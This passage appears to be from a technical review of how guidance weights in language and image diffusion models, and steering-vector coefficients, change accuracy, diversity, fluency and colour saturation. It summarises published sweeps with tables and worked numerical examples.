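| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% | 53.3% | 36.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.3% | 70.4% | 65.6% | 90.4% | 79.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% |

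On IFEval, every model improved at γ = 2 and declined at γ = 3, where all but Llama scored lower than they had without guidance. The experiment tested only three weights, which is too few to locate the best one more precisely.

The specialist test asked models to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse everything else. Guidance increased refusals of ordinary off-topic questions, from 18% to 81% for Llama at γ = 3. However, Llama also went from answering nearly all questions in the assigned field to fewer than half. The paper describes in-domain acceptance as stable or rising, but its results show a decline in all five models. Restrictive instructions combine a request to answer some questions with a request to refuse others, and guidance seems to have amplified the request to refuse more.

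A test of role-play shows a similar side effect. Without guidance, Qwen 2.5 14B still solved 91% of the problems when told to imitate a student who is weak at math. Its accuracy fell to 31.5% at γ = 2 and 11% at γ = 3, as the role required. But its accuracy also fell when it played a strong student, from 92.5% without guidance to 90% at γ = 2 and 75.5% at γ = 3. A separate measure of how far models adopted an assigned persona's opinions kept rising up to γ = 3 in all five models. Models can therefore be guided more strongly when they are adopting an attitude than when they must get a calculation or a format exactly right.

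Other contrasts can have a much narrower useful range, so a weight that works for one may ruin the output with another. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) applies the arithmetic to models that run the same layers several times, pushing the prediction away from a weaker reference. With Ouro-1.4B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 8 points at the equivalent of γ = 1.8 and by 20 points at γ = 2. On HumanEval, the losses were 10 and 22 points.

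### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models, which start from blanks, can run without the prompt by replacing it with blanks too, as *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains. At each step, the program then applies the guidance rule to the predictions for the unfinished text. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version that works on the model's internal features and needs only one run.

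According to the 2025 survey, guidance promotes diversity by making generic responses less common. That may be true across different prompts, but guidance can also make answers to the same prompt more alike. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, measured this with a small model that paraphrases questions by removing noise from the vectors that represent words. As the guidance weight γ rose, diversity fell, while quality, measured by overlap with human paraphrases, peaked at γ = 2.5 and then declined. In one example, the model had room for eight tokens to paraphrase a long complaint about a lost Gmail password. It wrote five different questions at γ = 1, but at γ = 2.5, three of the five were "how do i reset gmail password?"

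Buzzard suggests that quality falls partly because both predictions are often close to the same word late in the process. The difference between them is then mostly error, which guidance magnifies. *Projected Autoregression* (2026), which also generates text as continuous vectors, reports the best results at weights between 1.5 and 3 and less diversity at higher weights.

He, Rojas and Tao (2025) derive a related effect mathematically in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, for data made up of several classes. When guidance steers the model toward one class, it amplifies the outputs found only in that class and suppresses those shared with other classes. "Hotel" lost its probability in the sailing example in the same way.

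Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) ran the most detailed sweep in *Commitment Before Realization*. They tested LLaDA-8B at nine guidance weights from 1 to 5 on 13 tasks, with 200 prompts per task and 24 outputs per prompt at each weight. They also measured perplexity under GPT-2 for seven of the tasks, using a smaller sample. The table shows three of these tasks.

| Task | Measure | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 | γ = 5 |
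|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use three given words | Success | 69% | 86% | 77% | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| | Perplexity | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 63 | 124 |
| Meet a length requirement | Success | 33% | 88% | 79% | 81% | 69% | 57% |
| | Perplexity | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 675 | 1,364 |
| Express a given sentiment | Success | 59% | 67% | 65% | 64% | 62% | 58% |
| | Perplexity | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 70 | 132 |

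In these tasks, the success rate was highest at γ = 1.5. Perplexity was also lowest at that weight in all seven tasks that Zhou and colleagues measured, so a little guidance improved both success and fluency. Higher weights reduced fluency much faster than they reduced success. At γ = 5, the success rate on the sentiment task had fallen back to its unguided level, and perplexity was higher than without guidance.

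When the instruction was to avoid commas, success kept rising from 49% at γ = 1 to 89% at γ = 4.5, while some other tasks peaked at lower weights. That improvement may be partly illusory, because broken text can easily contain no commas. Zhou and colleagues make this point about a different experiment, in which filling in many tokens at once raised both the no-comma score and perplexity.

They also work out when a small increase in guidance helps. Let q be the chance that the finished text succeeds after a given next step. As γ rises from 1, the average q initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance, over the possible next steps, between q and the log ratio that guidance rewards. Guidance therefore helps if steps that are distinctive of the prompt also tend to lead to success, and harms if they tend to lead to failure. It has no effect if all possible steps have the same ratio. This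 was common even for prompts that benefited overall.

Task averages hide large differences between prompts. Across all 13 tasks, 62% of prompts gained more than 10 percentage points in success at some weight above 1, and 23% already succeeded reliably without guidance. Another 9% lost more than 10 points at γ = 5 without a comparable gain at any lower weight. A second model, Dream-7B, had almost the same proportions.

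## Guidance weights in image generation

Researchers know more about how guidance affects variety in images than in text. An image model applies the guidance rule to its noise estimate at every step, from pure noise to the finished picture.

### One guided denoising step

A partly noisy image z is a mixture of a clean image x and random noise ε:

z = a·x + s·ε, where a² + s² = 1.

Generation starts near a = 0, where z is all noise, and ends at a = 1. At each step, the network estimates the noise in z. The program subtracts s times that estimate from z and divides by a to get a guess at the clean image. It then mixes the guess with slightly less noise than before and repeats.

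The noise estimate divided by −s approximates the gradient of log p(z|c), called the score. The score points in the direction that most quickly makes the noisy image z more probable given the prompt or class c. Adding the gradients of two log probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so an operator can combine distributions by combining noise estimates.

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. It uses a second network, a classifier, which estimates the probability p(c|z) that the noisy image belongs to a class such as malamutes. The program changes the noise estimate to

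estimate with the class − w·s·∇log p(c|z),

which moves the image in whatever direction makes the classifier more confident. Ordinary classifiers don't work here because this one has to recognize objects through heavy noise. There was also a doubt about the results. Small changes along a classifier's gradient are a known way to fool it, and both FID and Inception Score depend on an image-recognition network. Good scores might have meant only that the pictures fooled that network too.

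Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. As in text, p(c|z) is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z), so the gradient of its logarithm is the difference between two scores, and one network can supply both:

guided estimate = estimate without c + γ × (estimate with c − estimate without c).

"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" uses a weight w equal to γ − 1. The method requires hiding the class label from the model for some of the training examples. Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and hiding it 50% of the time gave worse results. The method steers with the difference between two learned estimates, which generally isn't the gradient of any classifier, so an attack on a classifier could not explain its good scores.

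### The first sweep of weights

Dhariwal and Nichol had already shown that stronger classifier guidance improves the Inception Score and reduces diversity. Ho and Salimans were the first to measure these effects for classifier-free guidance. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and generated 50,000 pictures at each weight. The table gives results for 128×128-pixel pictures made in 256 steps.

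| w | γ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID and the Inception Score both improve up to γ = 1.3, after which FID gets worse. By γ = 2, FID is slightly worse than without guidance, while the Inception Score has more than tripled. FID worsens when the pictures become too alike, but a generator that drew the same malamute every time could still get a high Inception Score if its other classes were equally recognizable. At 64×64 pixels, FID was best at an even lower weight, γ = 1.1.

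The loss of variety was visible in sample grids for a single class, and Ho and Salimans also noticed saturated colors in pictures made at γ = 4. Guidance also added computing time. Sampling with 128 steps took about as many runs of the main network as 256 steps of classifier guidance, and their best FID at that setting was 3.02, slightly worse than Dhariwal and Nichol's 2.97.

Neither measure isolates variety within a class. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi measured it in *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), using recall and the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different pictures a set contains. They generated ten pictures for each ImageNet class with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at a weight of 7.5. Recall was 0.503, and the Vendi Score was 4.27, so ten pictures had about as much variety as four completely different ones. Limiting guidance to part of the process raised recall to 0.564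 and the Vendi Score to 4.59, while precision hardly changed (0.833 against 0.826). The same limit on Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised the Vendi Score for sets of four pictures from 1.80 to 1.96. These results show that guidance reduces variety at typical settings, but not how quickly variety falls as γ increases, because the comparison did not test a range of weights.

### The intended target

The guidance rule combines scores as if the program were sampling from a distribution proportional to

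p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ).

This is the same tilted distribution as in text. A one-number example shows what it does. Let x measure how yellow a picture is, on a scale where pictures of all kinds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that pictures of sunflowers have mean 1 and variance 0.5. Apart from constants, the two log densities are −x²/2 and −(x − 1)², and combining them gives

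−γ(x − 1)² + (γ − 1)x²/2 = −(γ + 1)x²/2 + 2γx − γ.

This describes another normal distribution, with mean 2γ/(γ + 1) and variance 1/(γ + 1). At γ = 1, it matches the distribution of real sunflower pictures. At γ = 8, the mean is 1.78 and the variance is 0.11. The average guided picture would be yellower than six in seven real sunflower pictures, and nearly all guided pictures would be about equally yellow.

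The mean overshoots because guidance gives more weight to values of x where the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is higher, and this ratio is greatest at x = 2. Pictures that yellow are uncommon among pictures of sunflowers but even rarer among other pictures. "Brigantine" overtook "boat" in the sailing example for the same reason. As γ increases, the target's mean approaches x = 2 and its variance shrinks towards zero.

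### Why samplers miss it

Real samplers don't draw from this target, even with a perfect network. Doing so would require the score of the target after noise is added to it, but guidance adds noise to the two original distributions separately and then combines their scores. As Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) put it in *What does guidance do?*, noising and tilting do not commute, meaning that their order affects the result.

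In the sunflower example with γ = 8, image and noise have equal weight at the stage where a² = 0.5. Adding noise to the target at this stage gives a distribution with mean 1.26 and variance 0.56. Adding noise to the two original distributions and then combining them gives mean 2.06 and variance 0.27. The sampler therefore moves toward values that are too extreme and too close together at this stage.

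The later steps don't correct the error. A sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, taking very small steps, follows the equation

dz/da = γ(2 − az)/(2 − a²)

from a = 0 to a = 1. The equation has an exact solution, in which the final variance is 0.5^γ. The table compares that result with the target.

| γ | Target: mean | Target: variance | Sampler: mean | Sampler: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
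| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.62 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 2.22 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.11 | 2.39 | 0.004 |

The sampler overshoots x = 2, the point that guidance rewards most. The mean of its samples peaks at 2.4 near γ = 7, then slowly returns towards 2 as γ increases further, while the variance keeps shrinking.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that two standard samplers, one that adds fresh noise and one that doesn't, produce different distributions under guidance, and that neither is the target distribution.

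### Samples at the edge of a class

Chidambaram and colleagues found that guidance can shift samples even when it should change nothing. Their data consist of two classes on a line that don't overlap, such as one between −2 and −1 and another between 1 and 2. For every point in the second class, p(c|x) is 1, and raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1, so the target is the class itself at every weight. Guided samples still crowd towards 2, the end farthest from the other class.

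Noise explains the difference because it blurs the two classes together. A noisy point near the middle could have come from either class, while a point further out almost certainly came from the second. Noisy data therefore have a slope in class probability that clean data lack, and guidance pushes the sample up that slope at every noisy step. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, at large weights, all but a tiny share of samples end up in a strip next to the far edge. Their bound on the strip's width shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln w), so raising w from 10 to 100 reduces the bound by less than a third.

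Chidambaram and colleagues also use this model to explain why images break down at high weights. A strongly guided sample first moves beyond the class, and the last steps then bring it back to the edge. Few training examples lie that far out, so the network can make large errors there and still have a low average error, which is what training measures. They prove that, for any average error above zero, there are data for which a large enough weight leaves most samples outside both classes.

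Their tests only partly support this account. They observed the swing in artificial data and handwritten digits, but not in ImageNet pictures, even with classifier guidance at γ = 25. The ImageNet samples did move steadily further in the direction that separated their class from the others. Above γ = 5, some color values fell outside the range a screen can display.

The push to the edge may apply only to some classes. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves an outward push for what it calls surface classes. A surface class is one where a flat boundary can pass through the class's average with the averages of all the other classes on one side. A class surrounded by others has no such outward direction, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof may still cover most real classes, because a thousand averages scattered through a space of many thousands of dimensions will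 usually all lie on the outside of the group.

A more serious objection is that the concentration at the edge may depend on the number of dimensions. Chidambaram and colleagues proved their results in one dimension. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) cites an analysis by Pavasovic and colleagues of data made up of two Gaussian clusters, in which the concentration vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Guided image models work in very many dimensions and still lose variety, so concentration at the edge is unlikely to be the whole cause.

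*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proves that guidance reduces the average of 1/p(c|x) for almost any kind of data. This average is large when even a few samples are hard to recognize as members of their class. It stays constant during denoising without guidance, but every guided step reduces it by an amount that depends on the weight and on the squared difference between the two scores. The improvement holds only on average. When Li and Jiao generated 20,000 ImageNet pictures, guidance made some of them less recognizable at every weight they tested below w = 10. Improving the worst samples is consistent with the early improvement in FID, but the theorem doesn't limit how much guidance can reduce variety.

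### What early and late guidance do

Most prompts allow several kinds of picture, so Jin, Shi and Gu represent the pictures for a prompt as several Gaussian clusters, each narrower than the single Gaussian they use for pictures without a prompt. They divide the generation process into three stages.

In the first stage, noise hides almost everything, and the network's best guess at the clean image is an average over all the clusters. Suppose 70% of bathroom pictures belong to a cluster at +1 and 30% to one at −1. The guess with the prompt is then their average, 0.4. The guess without the prompt is about 0, so guidance at γ = 8 moves the combined guess to 3.2, well past the larger cluster at +1.

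In the second stage, the clusters become distinguishable and each sample settles into one of them. For two clusters, Jin, Shi and Gu prove that the smaller one keeps a region from which samples always reach it, at any guidance weight. The smaller cluster becomes rare because the first stage has already moved most samples out of that region. In the third stage, each sample moves towards the center of its cluster, and guidance strengthens this movement, so pictures of the same kind become more alike in their details.

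Two demonstrations fit the account. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean," strong guidance in the early steps produced mostly large windows and cool tones, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts and colors. For a futuristic city, Jin, Shi and Gu ran the model partway, added small random changes, and let it finish. With weak guidance throughout, the finished pictures differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103. When guidance became strong in the late steps, the error was 0.0025 and the flying cars were nearly identical.

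These results come from single prompts, and the broader measurements are less clear. As the constant weight rose from 3 to 5, 7 and 9, the paper's diversity score showed no steady decline (1.07, 1.10, 1.11 and 1.08), while FID worsened from 28.3 to 39.0. The diversity score might miss a loss of real variety, because damaged pictures can differ from each other in their damage.

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi provide further evidence about the first stage. They measured the distance, at the first step, between the clean images that the model predicts with and without the prompt. Across 1,000 prompts, larger distances were associated with less variety (rank correlation −0.4). The prompts themselves could explain this. "Van Gogh painting," for instance, tends to produce copies of *The Starry Night*, and such a prompt might both change the prediction a lot and have few typical results.

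Li and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to reduce the distance, without changing the guidance weight. Recall rose from 0.503 to 0.569 and the Vendi Score from 4.27 to 4.69, which suggests that the early pull causes some of the loss. They also ran an artificial example with one dominant cluster and eight smaller ones, using exact scores instead of a network. At a weight of 7.5, samples from ordinary starting noise reached only five of the nine clusters, and network errors could not have caused this because no network was used.

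### A pull towards one picture

Pfrommer and colleagues also use several clusters, but they place the cluster centers at equal distances from the overall average. They model the distribution without a prompt as a single cluster with the same spread as each of the others. They keep it this simple because image models produce much poorer pictures without a prompt. With these assumptions, they can work out exactly what a sampler that adds no fresh noise produces.

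Guidance at weight γ follows the same paths that would turn noise of variance γ into an enlarged version of the class. In that version, every cluster center lies γ times as far from the overall average, and every cluster has γ times its original variance. But the sampler starts from noise of variance 1, so its starting points are too close to zero. The result is the enlarged class with each picture's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

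exp(−(γ − 1)‖n‖² / 2γ),

where n is the starting noise that leads to that picture. The factor is greatest at n = 0. Guided samples therefore have exaggerated features and also gather around one particular picture, the one that the model would produce from no noise at all.

The gathering has a limit in this model. As γ grows, the fraction (γ − 1)/2γ approaches one half. The starting noise that leads to a given picture also depends on γ, but Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the factor still never becomes narrower than the original spread of a cluster.

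Pfrommer and colleagues tested these predictions on FLUX-Klein-9B, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageNet models they trained themselves. Higher weights moved samples along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. The zero-noise picture was harder to obtain, because the models had not been trained on inputs without noise and sometimes produced badly distorted images from them. The researchers instead removed only the coarse patterns, which determine the layout, from the starting noise and kept the fine grain.

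The most direct test used FLUX-Klein with prompts that produced two types of picture almost equally often at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. Across pictures generated from 512 starting noises, the type that matched the picture generated from zero noise became more common as γ increased. Some pictures of the other type remained even at high weights, as the theory predicts.

In the model of Pfrommer and colleagues, a sample that starts from zero noise first moves towards the weighted average of the clusters, which agrees with the first stage that Jin, Shi and Gu describe. Under both accounts, a cluster much larger than the others should gain. The zero-noise model adds a prediction for clusters of about equal size.

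### How much variety is left

In one account, late guidance keeps reducing the variety within a cluster, while in the other the reduction stops at a limit. This apparent disagreement comes from their different assumptions about spread. Suppose that both distributions are Gaussian, as in the sunflower example, and that the variance with the prompt is a fraction v of the variance without it. The same exact solution then gives guided samples a variance of v^γ times the variance without the prompt.

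A weight of 8 leaves a variance of 0.004 if v is 0.5 and 0.43 if v is 0.9. If v is 1, guidance moves the average without reducing the variance. Jin, Shi and Gu assume that v is less than 1. Pfrommer and colleagues set it to 1 for every cluster but call this unrealistic, because they expect pictures generated without a prompt to vary more. They regard their results as complementary to the earlier Gaussian analyses.

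Real pictures probably include both cases. Sunflower pictures may vary in lighting as much as pictures in general but vary much less in color. If the two qualities are independent, guidance reduces the variation in color but not in lighting. No single measure of diversity would then fully describe the loss.

Findings still conflict on where samples gather. Chidambaram and colleagues find them at the point farthest from the other classes, while in the model of Pfrommer and colleagues the outer parts of the enlarged clusters become thinner. Both models move samples away from the overall average, but only the model of Chidambaram and colleagues gives the classes hard edges. There is no agreed boundary between an image of a strange sunflower and an image of something that is no longer a sunflower, so it is hard to say which model fits images better.

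### Why colors become too strong

The sunflower example shows a simple form of oversaturation, because the guided average is yellower than almost any real sunflower picture. Researchers have proposed more specific, overlapping causes.

Jin, Xiao and colleagues attribute saturated colors at high guidance weights to large values in the latent, a compressed representation of the picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5 removes noise from the latent, and a separate decoder then turns it into a picture. Using 100 prompts, they found that the average length of the latent vector grew with the guidance weight and that longer latents gave more saturated pictures. They explain the growth by the outward push on surface classes. When they rotated the prediction towards the prompt and limited its length, colors stayed natural at high weights, which supports their explanation. The decoder can't be essential to the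 problem, though, since Ho and Salimans's model worked directly on pixels and also produced saturated colors.

The APG method splits the guidance term into one part parallel to the model's prediction and another at right angles to it. The APG paper attributes oversaturation to the parallel part, which mainly makes the prediction longer, so this explanation is close to the previous one. Tests of the method give mixed support. In experiments by Jin, Shi and Gu, weakening the parallel part reduced saturation slightly at a weight of 3, from 0.283 to 0.266, but at a weight of 9 saturation was about 0.57 with or without the change.

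Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, look instead at how changes add up over time. They separate the model's predictions into fine detail and broad areas of color. Pictures were still oversaturated after they removed the fine detail, so they concluded that the broad areas were responsible. Setting parts of the broad areas to zero reduced the oversaturation where the signal barely changed between steps, but not where it changed a lot. Their explanation is that a high weight multiplies the small, similar push a pixel receives at every step, until the pixel becomes fully white or fully colored.

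Their illustration is weaker than the experiment. It contrasts steady pushes of +0.1 on a pixel with pushes that alternate between +0.3 and −0.2, which they describe as self-correcting. But the alternating pushes still average +0.05, so the pixel would drift in the same direction at half the speed.

Song and Lai tested a correction that weakens the slowly changing signal. The table compares it with ordinary guidance.

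| Model | γ | Saturation: ordinary | Saturation: corrected | FID: ordinary | FID: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 37.5 | 38.7 |
| | 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| | 15 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| | 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 96.4 | 90.9 |
| | 15 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 112.7 | 94.2 |

The correction slightly worsens FID at γ = 5 but improves it at higher weights. It also weakens guidance overall, which could account for some of the benefit. On Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, APG reduced saturation slightly more than the correction did, to 0.36, but its FID was worse, at 105.8.

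The number of steps also matters, because a weight that works well with many steps can oversaturate the same image with few. Jin, Shi and Gu argue that strong guidance enlarges the sample early on and that large steps make the process unstable. At a constant weight of 9, increasing the number of network evaluations from 10 to 20 reduced saturation from 0.574 to 0.476 and improved FID from 39.0 to 29.1. With 10 evaluations, a schedule that kept guidance weak at the beginning and end reduced saturation to 0.298.

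## How the size of an activation push changes the output

The effect of a steering coefficient such as α = 5 depends on the steering vector's length and direction, and on where in the network the vector is added.

### Building the vector

Most steering vectors are the difference between the average stream vectors h, at a chosen layer, for two sets of text:

v = (average h for texts with the quality) − (average h for texts without it).

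Features the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, largely cancel, which leaves v with the consistent differences between them, including accidental ones. If the cheerful texts also happen to be shorter, the vector for cheerfulness will partly represent brevity.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to define a concept such as joy and then write first-person sentences as if it were that concept. They collected 500 responses and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each. The other set was either 500 responses about the opposite concept or 500 texts that the model to be steered had written from an empty prompt. Steering still worked when they cut each set to ten texts, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* uses 50 texts in each.

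Closely matched pairs of prompts reduce accidental differences between the two sets. To make a pirate vector, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses 100 pairs in which one version also contains the phrase "respond in pirate speak", and records the activations at the marker that opens the model's reply, before the model has written anything. Researchers can also train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and use its weights as the vector, or adjust a vector by trial and error until the model produces the wanted text.

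### Why coefficients from different papers don't compare

Published coefficients differ by a factor of thousands. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model became more accurate on two sets of reasoning questions as the coefficient α rose from zero, but its accuracy began to fall at 0.5, a strength the paper calls excessively large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested coefficients up to 200, and up to 2,000 when they rescaled the vectors to length 1. Readers can't tell from the coefficients alone which experiment pushed the activations harder.

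The effect of a push depends on the layer where it is added as well as on its length. The norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a push of fixed length changes the stream's direction less in a late layer than in an early one. An early push also passes through more layers, which can amplify, transform or cancel it.

Some researchers push at many layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds vectors at each of layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B. These additions accumulate, so sixteen equal pushes in one direction would add up to a push sixteen times as large, ignoring how the layers respond.

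The effect of a push also depends on which token positions receive it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues normally push every position in the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a version that pushes only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. The push can then affect later words only through attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and through the words it has already changed.

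Stating the push as a share of the stream vector's length removes some of the confusion. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) aims for about 15%, which it describes as the effective range in earlier work. A push of that size at right angles to the stream vector turns it by 8.5 degrees. But the best strength varies by trait, whatever the unit. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the pirate vector changed behavior most at α = 100 and a Shakespeare vector at α = 150, though both have length 1 and are applied at layer 16.

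### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied how the output should change with α, whatever its units. Real networks are too complicated to solve exactly, so they analyzed a much simpler model that replaces all the layers with a single adjustable vector h for each context. A matrix W turns h into logits, as happens at the end of a real model.

The data are also simple. The vocabulary divides into separate groups of tokens, each of which is a concept. A context contains tokens from only one group, and every token is more likely after a context from its own group than after any other. For example, a lowercase "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond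 to a fixed list of words.

These assumptions make the effect of steering easy to derive. If the model is perfect, the logit of token z after context c is ln p(z|c) plus a constant that is the same for every token. The vector v is a difference between two averages of h, so multiplying it by W gives a difference between two averages of log probabilities, again apart from a constant:

M(z) = (average of ln p(z|c) over contexts with the concept) − (average of ln p(z|c) over contexts without it).

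Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens that are typical of the concept and negative for tokens typical of the contrasting texts. Adding αv to h adds αM(z) to each logit, and softmax removes the constants, so

steered probability of z ∝ p(z)·exp(αM(z)).

This is tilting, with α as the strength and M as the quality it rewards.

### Most words rise and then fall

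Suppose a researcher steers a model towards joy as it continues the text "The afternoon was", and there are three candidates for the next word. "Long" has a probability of 90% and M = 0, "pleasant" has 9% and M = 1, and "ecstatic" has 1% and M = 2. The table applies the formula to these values.

| α | long | pleasant | ecstatic | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
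| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 2.25 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

"Pleasant" is a joyful word, and a mild push makes it more likely. Its probability peaks at about 32% near α = 2.25, then falls as "ecstatic" takes over, with almost all the probability on "ecstatic" by α = 6. An operator who wants the output to describe a pleasant afternoon would get a better result from α = 2 than from α = 6.

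The derivative of the formula explains the peak:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − E_α[M]),

where E_α[M] is the average of M over the steered probabilities. A word gains as long as its M is above the average. But steering raises the average, and once the average passes a word's M, that word starts to lose. Only the words with the highest M never fall, and only those with the lowest M never rise.

Words outside the target concept therefore peak first. In the simplified model, every target word has a positive M and every other word has an M of zero or less, so the rising average passes the other words' values first. If the text began gloomily, a push towards joy would at first favor neutral words over gloomy ones, then joyful words over neutral ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that α has a useful range, in which target words have become more likely but a few of them don't yet dominate the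 output. The peaks depend on the context, so this range differs between prompts.

In the example, the variety of the output, measured by entropy, also rises and then falls. Entropy is 0.52 bits without steering, 1.58 at α = 2.25 (almost the maximum for three words), and 0.16 at α = 6. Pushing against a confident prediction can make the output less predictable before making it monotonous.

### The concept as a whole follows an S-curve

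As the push gets stronger, the combined probability of joyful words rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off near 100%, even though the probabilities of individual joyful words rise and fall. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the combined probability of the target concept's words always follows this pattern in their model.

If every target word had M = m and every other word had M = 0, steering would multiply the concept's odds by e^(αm), exactly as a logit bias of αm would. The log-odds would then rise linearly with α, so the probability would follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve. When M varies between words, the log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M among target words minus the average M among the rest. In the example, this rate increases from 1.1 at the start towards 2, so the curve is a little steeper at the top than a pure logistic one.

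A concept that starts out rarer needs a stronger push, as with a logit bias. With m = 1, a concept that starts at a probability of 10% reaches 50% at α = 2.2, while one that starts at 1% needs α = 4.6.

Two other papers report the same shape. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept. This account also predicts that log-odds rise in a straight line as α increases. In experiments that steered models towards assigned personas, the share of matching answers followed an S-curve. The main analysis covers only the range of α in which more steering always strengthened the persona.

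*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steered models towards a long time horizon with coefficients from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic curve to each of 468 sweeps. The median R² was 0.99999. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper measured the effect with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's final layer, instead of with generated text. The usual kind of probe ends in a logistic function, so it will produce an S-curve whenever the activations move steadily. The sweeps do show how much the starting point matters. The median coefficient needed to reach 50% was 0.33 in one condition and 0.47 in the other. In one case, Gemma 2 2B already had a probability of 93% without steering, so there was no threshold to find.

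Concepts other than the target don't all respond alike. One whose words all have lower M than any other word declines steadily. One whose words lie in the middle may rise for a while, but then loses all its probability. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this second kind as returning to its unsteered level, but their formula gives a limit of zero.)

### The first small push is cheap

To measure the damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, they prove that steering raises it by about

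α²/2 × the variance of M,

averaged over contexts. Near zero, a plot of cross-entropy against α is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point at no steering.

In the example, the variance of M is 0.118. Cross-entropy rises by 0.0006 nats at α = 0.1 and by 0.0025 at α = 0.2. At the same values of α, the probability of a joyful word rises from 10% to 11.0% and then 12.2%. As with any small tilt, doubling α roughly doubles the gain in probability and quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. The approximation soon underestimates that rise. At α = 2, it predicts an increase of 0.24 nats, but the exact increase is 0.53.

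Steering can help a model answer certain questions better while making it worse at predicting general text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance because their analysis assumes a perfect predictor, which can only get worse. That conclusion doesn't extend to every task a real model performs. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, a broad range of coefficients improved accuracy on both sets of questions.

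### How a large push erases the prompt

The simplified model leaves out normalization. A typical transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each block reads it, and again before computing the logits. This preserves the vector's direction but discards its original length.

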